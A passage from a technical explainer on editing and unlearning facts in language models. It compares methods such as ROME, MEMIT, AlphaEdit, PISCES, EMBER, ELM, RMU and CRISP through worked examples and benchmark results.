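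The denominator is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$, so the key $(1, 0)$ receives $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$ of the intended change and the key $(0, 1)$ receives $1/1.25 = 0.8$. Both keys overlap equally with $k_*$, but ordinary text uses the first coordinate more, so a change there would disturb more stored values. The formula therefore puts most of the change on the second coordinate.

Suppose $k_*$ is the key for "Harry" the wizard. A use of the name that shares only the common coordinate gets a fifth of the edit, and one that shares only the rare coordinate gets four fifths. Every "Harry" starts from the same embedding, and the name is rare in general text, so the keys for the wizard and the prince probably overlap mostly in rarely used directions, where ROME makes its biggest changes. ROME would then protect "Prince Harry" much less than "George". The edit leaves another sense unchanged only if $k_*^\top C^{-1}k$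 is zero, as it is for the key $(4, -1)$.

Random openings make this worse, because they make $k_*$ an average of the keys for "Harry" across contexts. To edit only one sense, it is better to use openings that establish that sense, such as "At the school for wizards, Harry", and to pick a layer where the two senses already have distinct representations.

Counting the prince's keys more heavily in $C$ can also protect him directly. If his key is $(0, 1)$, adding nine extra copies of it to $C$ makes the diagonal 4 and 10. His share falls from 0.8 to 0.29, and the share of $(1, 0)$ rises from 0.2 to 0.71. Because the two keys add up to $k_*$, their shares must add up to 1, so lowering the share for one use of the name here raises it for the other.

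### Many edits at once: MEMIT

Removing an association usually takes more than one edit, since "MacBook" should stop evoking "macOS" and "Siri" as well as "Apple". Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to thousands of simultaneous edits. Their method, MEMIT, puts the keys to edit into a matrix $K_1$ and the differences between the wanted and current outputs into a matrix $R$. The change to $W$ is then the least-squares solution

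$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over sample text, multiplied by a weight (typically 15,000) that sets how much old memories count relative to new ones. ROME produces the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT balances fitting the new value against preserving old memories. With $C_0$ equal to the matrix $C$ above and a single edit, $k_*$ gets 0.56 of the intended change, and the other two keys get 0.11 and 0.44. These changes are all smaller than ROME's by the same factor, so MEMIT is no more selective than ROME for one word at one layer. Its advantage is that one can enter prompts that should be unaffected alongside the target prompts, with their intended change set to zero.

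MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, so that no single matrix has to change much. In GPT-J, it uses layers 3 to 8. It first finds the change to the hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of that change, then measures what is still missing and edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of the remainder. It continues this way until layer 8 supplies the rest. It has to measure the keys again after each step because every edit alters the inputs to the layers above.

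Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 true facts into GPT-J. The edited model correctly answered 96.7 percent of the edited prompts and 89.7 percent of their paraphrases, while its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0 to 26.6 percent. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, the model correctly answered only 21.0 percent of the edited prompts and 0.9 percent of the unrelated ones.

### Keeping out of the way of kept facts: AlphaEdit

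Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced MEMIT's compromise with a restriction on where the update may go. They collect the keys $K_0$ of 100,000 Wikipedia facts and compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, which are the independent directions those keys use. The eigenvalues measure how heavily the keys use each one. Directions with an eigenvalue of at most 0.01 count as unused, and a matrix $P$ projects onto them. The update becomes

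$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits and $I$ is the identity matrix, which keeps the update small. If the unused eigenvalues were exactly zero, the new matrix would return the old value for every key in $K_0$.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose the kept facts use only the second coordinate. The key $(0, 1)$ then receives none of the edit, but $(1, 0)$ receives as much of it as $k_*$ does. If the kept facts use both coordinates, $P$ is zero and no edit is possible. If a rare sense hardly appears among the 100,000 facts, its keys may lie mostly in the directions that count as unused, where AlphaEdit makes all of its changes. To be protected, the kept sense needs enough examples in $K_0$ to lift its directions above the cut-off.

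The table shows results for 2,000 CounterFact edits made in successive batches. The first two columns show how often the new answer was more likely than the old one. The last column shows how often the model kept the right answer for similar subjects.

| Model and method | Edited prompts (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
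| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT throughout, but Llama 3 still lost more than 20 points on similar subjects, so AlphaEdit's guarantee for sampled keys doesn't extend to all similar subjects.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced these scores in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and then tested the method with more edits. After 5,000 edits, success on the edited prompts had fallen to about 49 percent in Llama 3 8B and 48 percent in GPT-J. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J's success rate was back at 98 percent, but they could not say whether this recovery was real or came from the evaluation.

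Removing one association takes far fewer edits, so Suresh and Hariharan's results on other models matter more. AlphaEdit worked in Qwen2.5-3B but failed in Phi-3 and Gemma-2 after the usual 2,000 edits. In Gemma-2, success on edited prompts reached only 45 percent. They suspect the cause is a normalisation step after each MLP layer, which rescales the output and breaks the assumption that a change to $W$ only adds to the hidden state. They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text even where the probability scores matched those in the original paper. The published code for generating text was partly at fault, but fixing it did not make the edited models coherent.

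### From replacing a fact to removing one

The formulas for $\hat W$ and $\Delta$ work for any target value, so the choice between replacement and removal comes down to how one computes $v_*$. ROME looks for a value that makes a single new word likely. More generally, one can choose a whole distribution $q$ for the next word and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{c \in T} D\big(q \,\Vert\, p_v(\cdot \mid c)\big) + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c \in S} D\big(p_v(\cdot \mid c) \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

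Here $p_v$ is the model's prediction with $v$ as the MLP output, $D$ is the KL divergence, $T$ is the set of target prompts, and $S$ is the set of kept prompts. If $q$ puts all its probability on "HP" and $S$ contains only "The MacBook is a", the objective is the same as ROME's.

The specification of the edit determines $q$, which can put all the probability on "HP" or on "I don't know", or copy the base rate, the model's prediction when "laptop" replaces "MacBook". A flat distribution is more sensible over plausible answers, such as computer makers, than over the whole vocabulary, which would make the model write random words. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used a target close to the base rate, training the model to give the answer it had produced when noise hid the subject. They also tried erasure without a replacement, by minimising the probability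 of the true answer.

The second half of the formula matters more for removal than for replacement. ROME edits the output at "MacBook", before the model has processed the rest of the sentence, so the same value $v_*$ is used in every sentence about MacBooks. A value that makes the model answer "I don't know" after "The MacBook is made by" may well do the same after "The MacBook weighs". A single prompt of the form "The MacBook is a" does little to prevent this, so $S$ should include the prompts for the other senses and uses.

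"Harry" is a special case because "Potter" is usually the next word. When it is, the model predicts "Potter" from the edited position, so the edit can act on the prediction without relying on later attention heads.

### Washing out facts in bulk

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, compared an adapted MEMIT with a method designed for removal. In the adapted version, every target fact gets the same new answer, the token that marks the end of a text. Their own method, LAW (Large Scale Washing), has no target answer. It looks for the update that changes the outputs for the unwanted keys $K_w$ as much as possible, with a limit $\beta$ on the disturbance to all keys:

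$$\text{maximise } \lVert \Delta K_w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\lVert \Delta K \rVert^2}{\lVert K \rVert^2} \le \beta$$

Solving this requires a search. Wang and colleagues start from MEMIT's update and allow 10 percent more disturbance than that update causes. They edit several layers in turn and drop each fact from the list once the model no longer produces it.

The largest test used 332,036 facts drawn from Wikipedia data. The facts to remove were the 26,896 that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly and the 40,182 that GPT-J could. The table gives the share of these facts that the model still produced within its next ten tokens, and its average accuracy on three general tests of language and reasoning.

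| Model and method | Target facts recalled (%) | General tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 100 | 51.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 29.7 | 50.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, LAW | 19.3 | 48.3 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 100 | 65.6 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 25.4 | 64.4 |
| GPT-J, LAW | 13.9 | 63.9 |

LAW removed more facts than MEMIT but harmed the model slightly more. Several methods that train the model against the facts reduced recall to zero, but they badly damaged the model, which then scored about 17 percent on the general tests. On CounterFact, which has fewer facts, GPT-J retained 3.1 percent of the target facts after LAW and 20.6 percent after MEMIT.

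Much of LAW's success seems to come from its starting point. On zsRE, a smaller question-answering set, GPT-2 XL still recalled 88 percent of the target facts when the search started from random numbers, but only 0.1 percent when it started from MEMIT's update with the same limit.

The algebra suggests why. For a single key, the best update under LAW's constraint has the form $u\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$, which is ROME's update with an arbitrary vector $u$ in place of $\Lambda$. The shares of 0.2 and 0.8 in the earlier example would be the same. But nothing in the objective favours a $u$ that lowers "Apple" over one that lowers "keyboard", so only the starting point directs the edit at the unwanted answer. This makes LAW a poor choice for removing a single association. Wang and colleagues present it as a tool for large sets of facts written as subject, relation and object, and say removing knowledge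 stated in plain text might be harder.

LAW also measures its keys at the last word of the prompt, such as "by" in "ChatGPT is developed by", whereas ROME uses the last word of the subject. A key at "by" reflects the relation as well as the subject, so the edit could leave other facts about the subject unchanged. The edit could also miss an association that appears in sentences that don't express that relation.

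### Consistent edits for a whole entity

In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) used the MEMIT formula to remove everything a model knows about a person. Their target answer was an expression of ignorance such as "I don't know". They collected facts about the person from the database Wikidata, turned them into prompts and added paraphrases. They kept the prompts whose keys best covered the directions that the whole set uses, and found that about 70 per person were enough.

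MEMIT computes a separate change $\delta_j$ to the hidden state $h_j$ for each prompt, and these changes can pull in different directions. Consistency-Aware Editing (CAE) adds a penalty that draws each edited state towards the average of the ones before it:

$$\delta_j = \arg\min_{\delta}\; -\log p(\text{"I don't know"} \mid x_j, h_j + \delta) + \lambda\,\Big\lVert (h_j + \delta) - \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{i<j}(h_i + \delta_i) \Big\rVert^2$$

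The method was tested on RWKU, a benchmark with 100 subjects such as Jackie Chan, using a fresh copy of the model for each subject. The table gives scores for Llama 3 8B. Lower scores are better in every column except the one for neighbours, which covers related facts that the model should keep.

| Method | Target, all questions | Target, reversed | Target, multiple choice | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
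| No edit | 79.6 | 88.0 | 75.9 | 90.7 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 47.5 | 81.8 | 76.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.3 | 77.0 | 84.1 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 29.6 | 30.0 | 72.2 |

CAE was the most effective at removal but also lost the most neighbouring facts. AlphaEdit was the least effective, perhaps because its projection protects much of the information that has to be removed. After editing with MEMIT, the model could still recognise the right answer in the multiple-choice test as well as before.

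Han and colleagues also erased five people from one model in sequence and report that earlier removals held. In the same results, however, scores fell for people who had not yet been erased. Erasing Jackie Chan cut the score for the next subject, listed only as Warren, from 0.76 to 0.26.

For "MacBook", one would keep only the prompts whose answer is "Apple". The consistency penalty would then help the edit work across different wordings, but it could also do harm, because it pulls all the edited states towards a single state that leads to "I don't know". Nothing in the objective preserves the model's other knowledge about a MacBook, so CAE would need the kept-prompt term from the formula for $v_*$. The choice of position matters less. In a comparison on ten subjects, editing at the subject's last token gave a target score of 12.9 and a neighbour score of 53.5, compared with 14.2 and 51.4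 at the prompt's last token.

### The reverse link needs its own edit

A ROME edit changes an association in only one direction. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" notes that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. This is because the update depends on the key at "Space Needle", and a prompt about Seattle that doesn't mention the tower produces different keys.

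The results for CAE are consistent with this. Its edits cut the score by 87 percent on simple questions about the person but by only 66 percent on reversed ones, even though the aim was to remove everything the model knew about the person. Removing the reverse link too requires a second edit, with "Apple" as the subject and "MacBook" as the unwanted answer. That edit could damage anything else the model knows about Apple, so it needs its own list of prompts whose answers should not change.

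### Does tracing show where to edit?

Locate-and-edit methods are based on the assumption that a fact is best changed where the model stores it. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing, edited various layers with ROME, and measured how far each edit raised the new answer's probability towards 1. If the assumption held, edits should have worked best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual choice in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

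ROME's high success rate may account for part of this result. Its edits scored above 96 percent on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, and when they used MEMIT or fine-tuning. It also held for erasure, where one would most expect the location of a fact to matter. Across all the variants they tried, tracing explained at most 3.2 percent more of the variation. They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

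A successful edit is little evidence that the edited weights held the information. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, computed the best possible edit at a given place in a model and found that such edits at random places could work as well as retraining the full model.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, accept the criticism of causal tracing but argue that a better way of locating facts helps. They tested this on facts about which sport an athlete plays, in two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B. They looked for the MLP layers where probe accuracy in predicting the sport from the athlete's name rose sharply, rather than tracing effects on the final answer. They then fine-tuned only those layers so that the model would give a different sport.

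Success on the original prompt format depends little on which layers are trained. But when Guo and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited in the lookup layers recovered about 20 percent of the lost knowledge, while those edited in the layers picked by causal tracing recovered up to 63 percent. In the causal-tracing models, probes could still read the original sport from early layers almost perfectly. The advantage of editing the lookup layers was much smaller when the task was to change every athlete in one sport.

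The results of Guo et al. and Hase et al. are compatible because the two studies measured different things. An edit almost anywhere in a model can change its answer, since a later layer can override an earlier one. Whether the old information remains in the model depends more on where the edit was made. Good localisation therefore matters more for removing information than for replacing it.

Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, so Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, trained models to store facts in known weights. The models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, learned the details of 1,200 invented people, split into six groups. Text about each group could update only its own randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights. Current unlearning methods scored well when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and the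 details could be recovered. When Boglioni and colleagues applied a simple gradient method to the correct weights, it removed the details well and made them much harder to recover.

This is good evidence that a correct location would help, but the setting is artificial. Training forced each group's details into a fixed set of weights, whereas an ordinary model may spread the link between "Harry" and "Potter" across its embeddings, attention heads and MLP layers. All of these experiments also used facts with a clear relation, and a looser association could behave differently. It is safer to use tracing or probes only to suggest a range of layers, then try the edit at several of them and choose among them by testing on prompts that were not used to compute the edit.

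## Editing interpretable features, and training a concept away

ROME and MEMIT update a weight matrix in a way that nobody can interpret directly. Other methods first split a model's weights or embeddings into features, directions that each represent one recognisable property, and then remove only the features tied to the unwanted concept. If the vector for "MacBook" were a sum of features for "laptop", "expensive" and "made by Apple", removing its link to Apple would mean subtracting the "made by Apple" feature.

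Several of these methods find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a vector $h$ as a combination of a few features from a long list:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature, and the matching entry of $a$ is its activation, the amount of that feature in $h$. The training loss penalises errors in the reconstruction $\hat h$ and activations above zero, so most activations end up at zero. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B uses 16,384 features to describe hidden states of 2,304 numbers.

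### PISCES

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, introduced PISCES, which removes a whole subject by editing features in the MLP weights. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum. If $v_j$ is column $j$ of the output matrix $W_F$, and $n_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ (one coordinate of the layer's intermediate vector), the output is $\sum_j n_j v_j$. An SAE that can split up the outputs should therefore be able to split up the vectors $v_j$ as well. The method has four steps:

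1. Multiply each feature by the model's output matrix to see which words it promotes or suppresses. Keep the features whose highest- or lowest-scoring words mostly concern the subject, then check them by hand.
2. Split every $v_j$ into features. Select the vectors in which a chosen feature $f$ has an activation of at least $\tau\,\hat a_f$, where $\hat a_f$ is the feature's largest activation in any $v_j$.
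3. In those vectors, replace the feature's activation with $-\mu\,\hat a_f$.
4. Rebuild each vector from its changed features and write it back into $W_F$.

The threshold $\tau$ limits how many vectors change. This matters because an SAE never reproduces a vector exactly, and small errors in many vectors add up.

Step 3 reverses the feature's effect instead of only removing it. If the feature's activation is 3 in one vector, its maximum is 5, and $\mu$ is 4, the new activation is −20, so a neuron that mildly promoted the subject now strongly suppresses it.

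Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven subjects, one at a time, from two models and tried 100 settings per method. The table gives each score as a percentage of the unedited model's score. The target questions were open-ended, and the last column shows scores on the same questions after brief training on text that was about the subject but didn't contain the answers.

| Model and method | Target questions | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Target after relearning |
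|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
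| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

PISCES removed only slightly more than the next best method, by 0.7 and 0.6 points, which is well within the margins of error. In Gemma, it did much less damage than ELM, which removed almost as much. In Llama, its only clear advantage over RMU was that less of the knowledge came back.

The results also depended on the SAE. PISCES worked best for golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, which had clear features of their own, and less well for uranium, which didn't. If an SAE has one feature for everything to do with Apple and none for "made by Apple", PISCES can only remove the broad feature.

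Suslik and colleagues later found a larger weakness in PISCES. The edited model rarely produces the answer but can often still recognise it. They tested eight subjects with both open and multiple-choice questions. In Llama, PISCES cut accuracy from 74.5 to 5.3 percent on open questions, but only from 86.2 to 51.5 percent on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25. In Gemma, multiple-choice accuracy was still 60.5 percent. These results used settings chosen to erase well on multiple choice. With settings chosen on open questions, Llama's multiple-choice accuracy was 76.0 percent. The gap between question types fits the way PISCES selects features, which is by the words they make the model write.

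### SNMF: features as groups of neurons

An SAE learns its directions from scratch. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, built features out of a model's own neurons instead. They recorded the neuron activations of an MLP layer for many tokens, put them into a matrix $A$ with one column per token, and split it by semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF):

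$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature made of a small group of neurons. Each row of $Y$ shows how strongly that group contributes to each token, so every feature comes with a list of the words that activate it. When Shafran and colleagues amplified a feature, the model's text moved towards the matching concept more reliably than with published SAEs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, also rates such features as competitive with SAEs, but notes that systematic comparisons at large scale are scarce.

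Shafran and colleagues also found that related features share neurons. The features for the days of the week have a core group of neurons in common, and each day also has some of its own. If Apple's products follow the same pattern, "MacBook" and "iPhone" share some neurons that promote "Apple", and an edit to those neurons would affect both words.

Suslik and colleagues turned SNMF into an erasure method. A feature $z$ writes in the direction $f = W_F z$, and if $\hat f$ is that direction scaled to length 1, the edit is

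$$W_F' = W_F - \delta\,\hat f \hat f^{\top} W_F$$

With $\delta = 1$, this is the projection used on word embeddings, applied to a weight matrix. A matching edit to $W_I$ makes the neurons less responsive to the concept. Of the two edits, the one to $W_I$ was more effective on its own, but it leaves the information in $W_F$, so the method uses both. It changes only the neurons that belong to the chosen features, which are fewer than 5 percent of the neurons in each layer.

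One Harry Potter feature in Gemma grouped "Ministry", "Defence", "Sorting", "Order", "Chamber" and "owls". These ordinary words have special uses in the books, so the factorisation can pick out something close to a word sense.

### EMBER: features in the embedding table

PISCES and SNMF leave the embeddings alone. EMBER (Embedding Erasure), the main method from Suslik and colleagues, edits them in four steps:

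1. Take 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about the subject and 300 from the rest of Wikipedia, and collect the embeddings of all the tokens they contain.
2. Factorise these embeddings as $E^\top \approx ZY$. Each column $z_i$ of $Z$ is a feature, and $Y_{it}$ is its contribution to token $t$. The algorithm solves for $Z$ and $Y$ in turn by least squares and regularly sets to zero all but the largest 1 percent of each feature's coefficients.
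3. Score each feature by how much more it contributes to tokens found only in the subject's sentences ($T_C$) than to those found only in the neutral ones ($T_N$):

$$\rho_i = \frac{\frac{1}{|T_C|}\sum_{t \in T_C}|Y_{it}|}{\frac{1}{|T_N|}\sum_{t \in T_N}|Y_{it}|}$$

4. Subtract the selected features $F$ from the embeddings of the tokens in $T_C$ that contain them:

$$e_t' = e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{it}\,z_i$$

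Only features that score above 2 get a further check. A language model describes what a feature's tokens have in common without seeing the subject's name, and a second prompt tests whether the description fits the subject. This left an average of 1.7 features per subject in Gemma and 2.6 in Llama, and one in each model for Harry Potter.

When features overlap, the subtraction changes other features less than a projection would. Suppose an Apple feature $z_1$ and a laptop feature $z_2$ both have length 1 and a dot product of 0.3, and the embedding of "MacBook" is $2z_1 + z_2$. Projecting out $z_1$ would subtract $2.3z_1$, because $z_2$ points slightly in the same direction. With $\delta = 1$, EMBER subtracts only $2z_1$, which leaves the laptop feature intact, but the new vector still has a component of 0.3 along the Apple feature.

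Suslik and colleagues often used much higher strengths. They tried values of $\delta$ from 0.5 to 200, and removal in Gemma improved quickly up to about 50. At 50, the coefficient of $z_1$ in the example would go from 2 to −98, so the edit would reverse the feature rather than remove it. For a word association, it would be safer to start at 1 and increase the strength only if the association remains.

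The experiments covered 18 subjects, including golf, heroin, Harry Potter and the Second World War, in Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER alone and combined with SNMF, RMU and CRISP. The table gives Llama's accuracy in percent.

| Method | Subject, multiple choice | Subject, open questions | Similar subjects, multiple choice | Similar subjects, open questions |
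|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84.4 | 67.1 | 92.4 | 79.3 |
| EMBER | 45.8 | 35.8 | 85.4 | 71.9 |
| SNMF | 43.8 | 10.7 | 75.1 | 53.2 |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1 | 6.7 | 76.4 | 56.1 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 43.4 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9 | 10.8 | 79.2 | 56.0 |
| RMU | 22.8 | 4.2 | 78.0 | 44.9 |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2 | 8.1 | 81.6 | 56.4 |

Adding EMBER to SNMF lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 43.8 to 29.1 percent, close to guessing. Adding it to RMU made almost no difference, as accuracy was already at the level of guessing. In all three cases, the combination preserved more knowledge of similar subjects, perhaps because the other method could then use milder settings. Even so, with SNMF and EMBER the model lost 16 points on multiple-choice questions about similar subjects and 23 points on open ones.

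EMBER helped more when the team trained the edited models on related text. In Llama, accuracy rose again to 70 percent after RMU and 76 percent after CRISP, but only to 47 and 52 percent when EMBER had also edited the embeddings. With SNMF and EMBER together, it reached 35 percent. Part of this improvement came from SNMF. In a repeat on five subjects, accuracy after relearning was 67.9 percent for RMU, 54.2 percent for SNMF and 40.8 percent for SNMF with EMBER.

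The number of features also matters. On eight subjects in Llama, EMBER alone reduced accuracy to 28.3 percent with 200 features, but only to 54.3 percent with 400. SAEs were a poor substitute for the factorisation. For Harry Potter, an SAE trained on hidden states produced features about magic and witchcraft, whereas the factorisation produced a cluster of names that included "Hogwarts", "Dumbledore" and "Hermione", which is more useful for removing a link between names.

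EMBER has to leave the output matrix unchanged, because even small changes to it badly damaged the models' writing. Gemma normally uses the same matrix for input and output, so anyone with the edited weights could copy the old embeddings back from the output matrix.

### Separate components for a subject and a relation

PISCES, SNMF and EMBER all remove a whole subject. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated a subject from the question asked about it. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and gave it prompts such as "The capital city of China is", each preceded by three worked examples.

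For each prompt, they recorded the five most active SAE features at every token and layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the tokens had a correlation above 0.9. They discarded features that were active on more than 1 percent of ordinary text, which left small connected groups, or components. To see what a component did, they set its features to zero while the model ran and looked at how the next word changed.

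One component represented China and another the idea of a capital city. The unedited model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 percent. Without the China component, its top answers were "Madrid" (39 percent), "Warsaw" and "Rome". Without the capital component, they were "the" (12 percent), "China" and "Beijing" (6.4 percent). The China component was the same whether the prompt was about the country's capital or its currency, and the component for a country's language was nearly the same for China and Nigeria.

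Deng and colleagues also swapped components by switching one off and amplifying another. When they replaced the China component with the Nigeria component in a question about China's language, the model's top answer was "English". Across ten countries and three relations (capital, currency and language), the model gave the intended new answer in 96 percent of cases when they changed the country, 93 percent when they changed the relation and 90 percent when they changed both. Using only the strongest feature of each component lowered these figures to 83, 83 and 75 percent, so the information is spread over several features. On verb tasks such as forming the past tense, swapping whole components succeeded in only 48, 23 and 19 percent of cases.

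This comes close to removing a single link because each fact depends on a combination of two components. Removing the China component affects everything about China, and removing the capital component affects every country's capital. Removing the capital component only when the China component is active would target China's capital and leave its currency unchanged. For the MacBook, the equivalent would be to switch off a "maker" component only when a "MacBook" component is active.

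Deng and colleagues didn't test such a condition. They did check whether removing country components damaged other answers, and accuracy stayed at 100 percent on other country facts and 93 percent on word translation. But they left out questions that overlapped with the removed pair, so the result probably doesn't show whether the model can still give China's currency after its capital is removed. They also made all their changes while the model was running, without editing its weights.

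A loose association is harder to isolate than a fact. In "She opened her MacBook and", a "maker" component may not be active, and the "MacBook" component itself may make the model more likely to mention Apple. Removing the association would then require finding the features inside that component that promote Apple's name and products. Switching each feature off and measuring the effect is a better way to find them than reading written descriptions of the features, since none of the descriptions in the components for Spain mentioned Spain.

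### Training instead of editing

ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) uses the model's own judgement of a text to decide what to remove. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, placed two different introductions before a passage, one attributing it to an expert on the subject and the other to a novice. Words that are more likely after the expert introduction reveal knowledge of the subject. For a text $c$ and next word $x$, the target distribution is

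$$p_{\text{target}}(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p(x \mid c)\left(\frac{p(x \mid \text{novice}, c)}{p(x \mid \text{expert}, c)}\right)^{\eta}$$

Suppose the model gives "Potter" a probability of 0.40, which rises to 0.60 after the expert introduction and falls to 0.10 after the novice one. If $\eta = 1$ and we treat all other words as a single outcome, the target probability is about 0.05. ELM trains small additions to the early layers to match the target distribution, while a second loss term keeps predictions on other text unchanged. Smaller models also need a third term that trains them to write fluently about the erased subject.

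Gandikota and colleagues judge the result by three criteria, along with resistance to adversarial prompts:

- *Innocence* means that the model shows no trace of the knowledge, in its answers or to a probe.
- *Seamlessness* means that it still writes fluent text when the subject comes up.
- *Specificity* means that its other abilities are unchanged.

Most of the tests of ELM used multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. In Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell from 64.4 to 29.7 percent on the biology questions and from 44.3 to 27.2 percent on the cybersecurity questions, while accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 58.5 to 56.6 percent. In Llama3-70B, biology accuracy fell similarly, from 82.4 to about 32 percent. Knowledge of Harry Potter was harder to remove. Llama-2-7B Chat's accuracy on that subject fell from 66.4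 to 38.3 percent, which is still well above guessing but lower than the 51.0 percent that remained after RMU. ELM also weakened knowledge of closely related subjects.

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the method that pushes hidden states towards random vectors, has no target for the model's words. The loss given in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) is

$$L = \lVert h'(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert h'(x_{\text{keep}}) - h(x_{\text{keep}}) \rVert^2$$

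Here $h$ and $h'$ are the hidden states at a chosen layer before and during training, $u$ is a random direction of length 1, and $c$ sets how far to push. The first term pushes the hidden states for the target text, and the second holds those for other text in place. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises such methods for ignoring which features a hidden state contains.

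CRISP (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) is more selective. It selects SAE features that are active more often and more strongly on the target text than on harmless text from the same field. It then trains small additions to the weights to reduce those features on the target text, while keeping the hidden states for harmless text close to the originals. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the dangerous biology questions fell from 68.3 to 30.9 percent, while accuracy on ordinary biology fell only from 76.8 to 74.1 percent. RMU lowered these scores to 34.5 and 67.8 percent. CRISP still made the model's writing on the subject less fluent, lowering its score from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2.

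The ranking of these methods depends on who tests them. Gandikota and colleagues found that ELM lowered accuracy on the biology questions to 32.2 percent in Llama3-8B-Instruct, while RMU lowered it only to 46.2 percent. In the CRISP tests on a closely related model, RMU did better than ELM, which lowered accuracy only to 41.4 percent. Tuning probably accounts for some of this disagreement. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) found that most settings for RMU either left the model unaffected or seriously damaged it.

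### One link or a whole subject

RMU only works on a whole subject. It overwrites the entire hidden state, so applying it to sentences about MacBooks would remove their associations with the keyboard and the price as well as with Apple. PISCES and the SNMF edit are also designed for whole subjects. They change what a neuron writes regardless of which word activates it, so editing neurons that "MacBook" shares with "iPhone" weakens both words' links to Apple. With SNMF, one could edit only the neurons that respond only to "MacBook", but any part of the link in shared neurons would remain.

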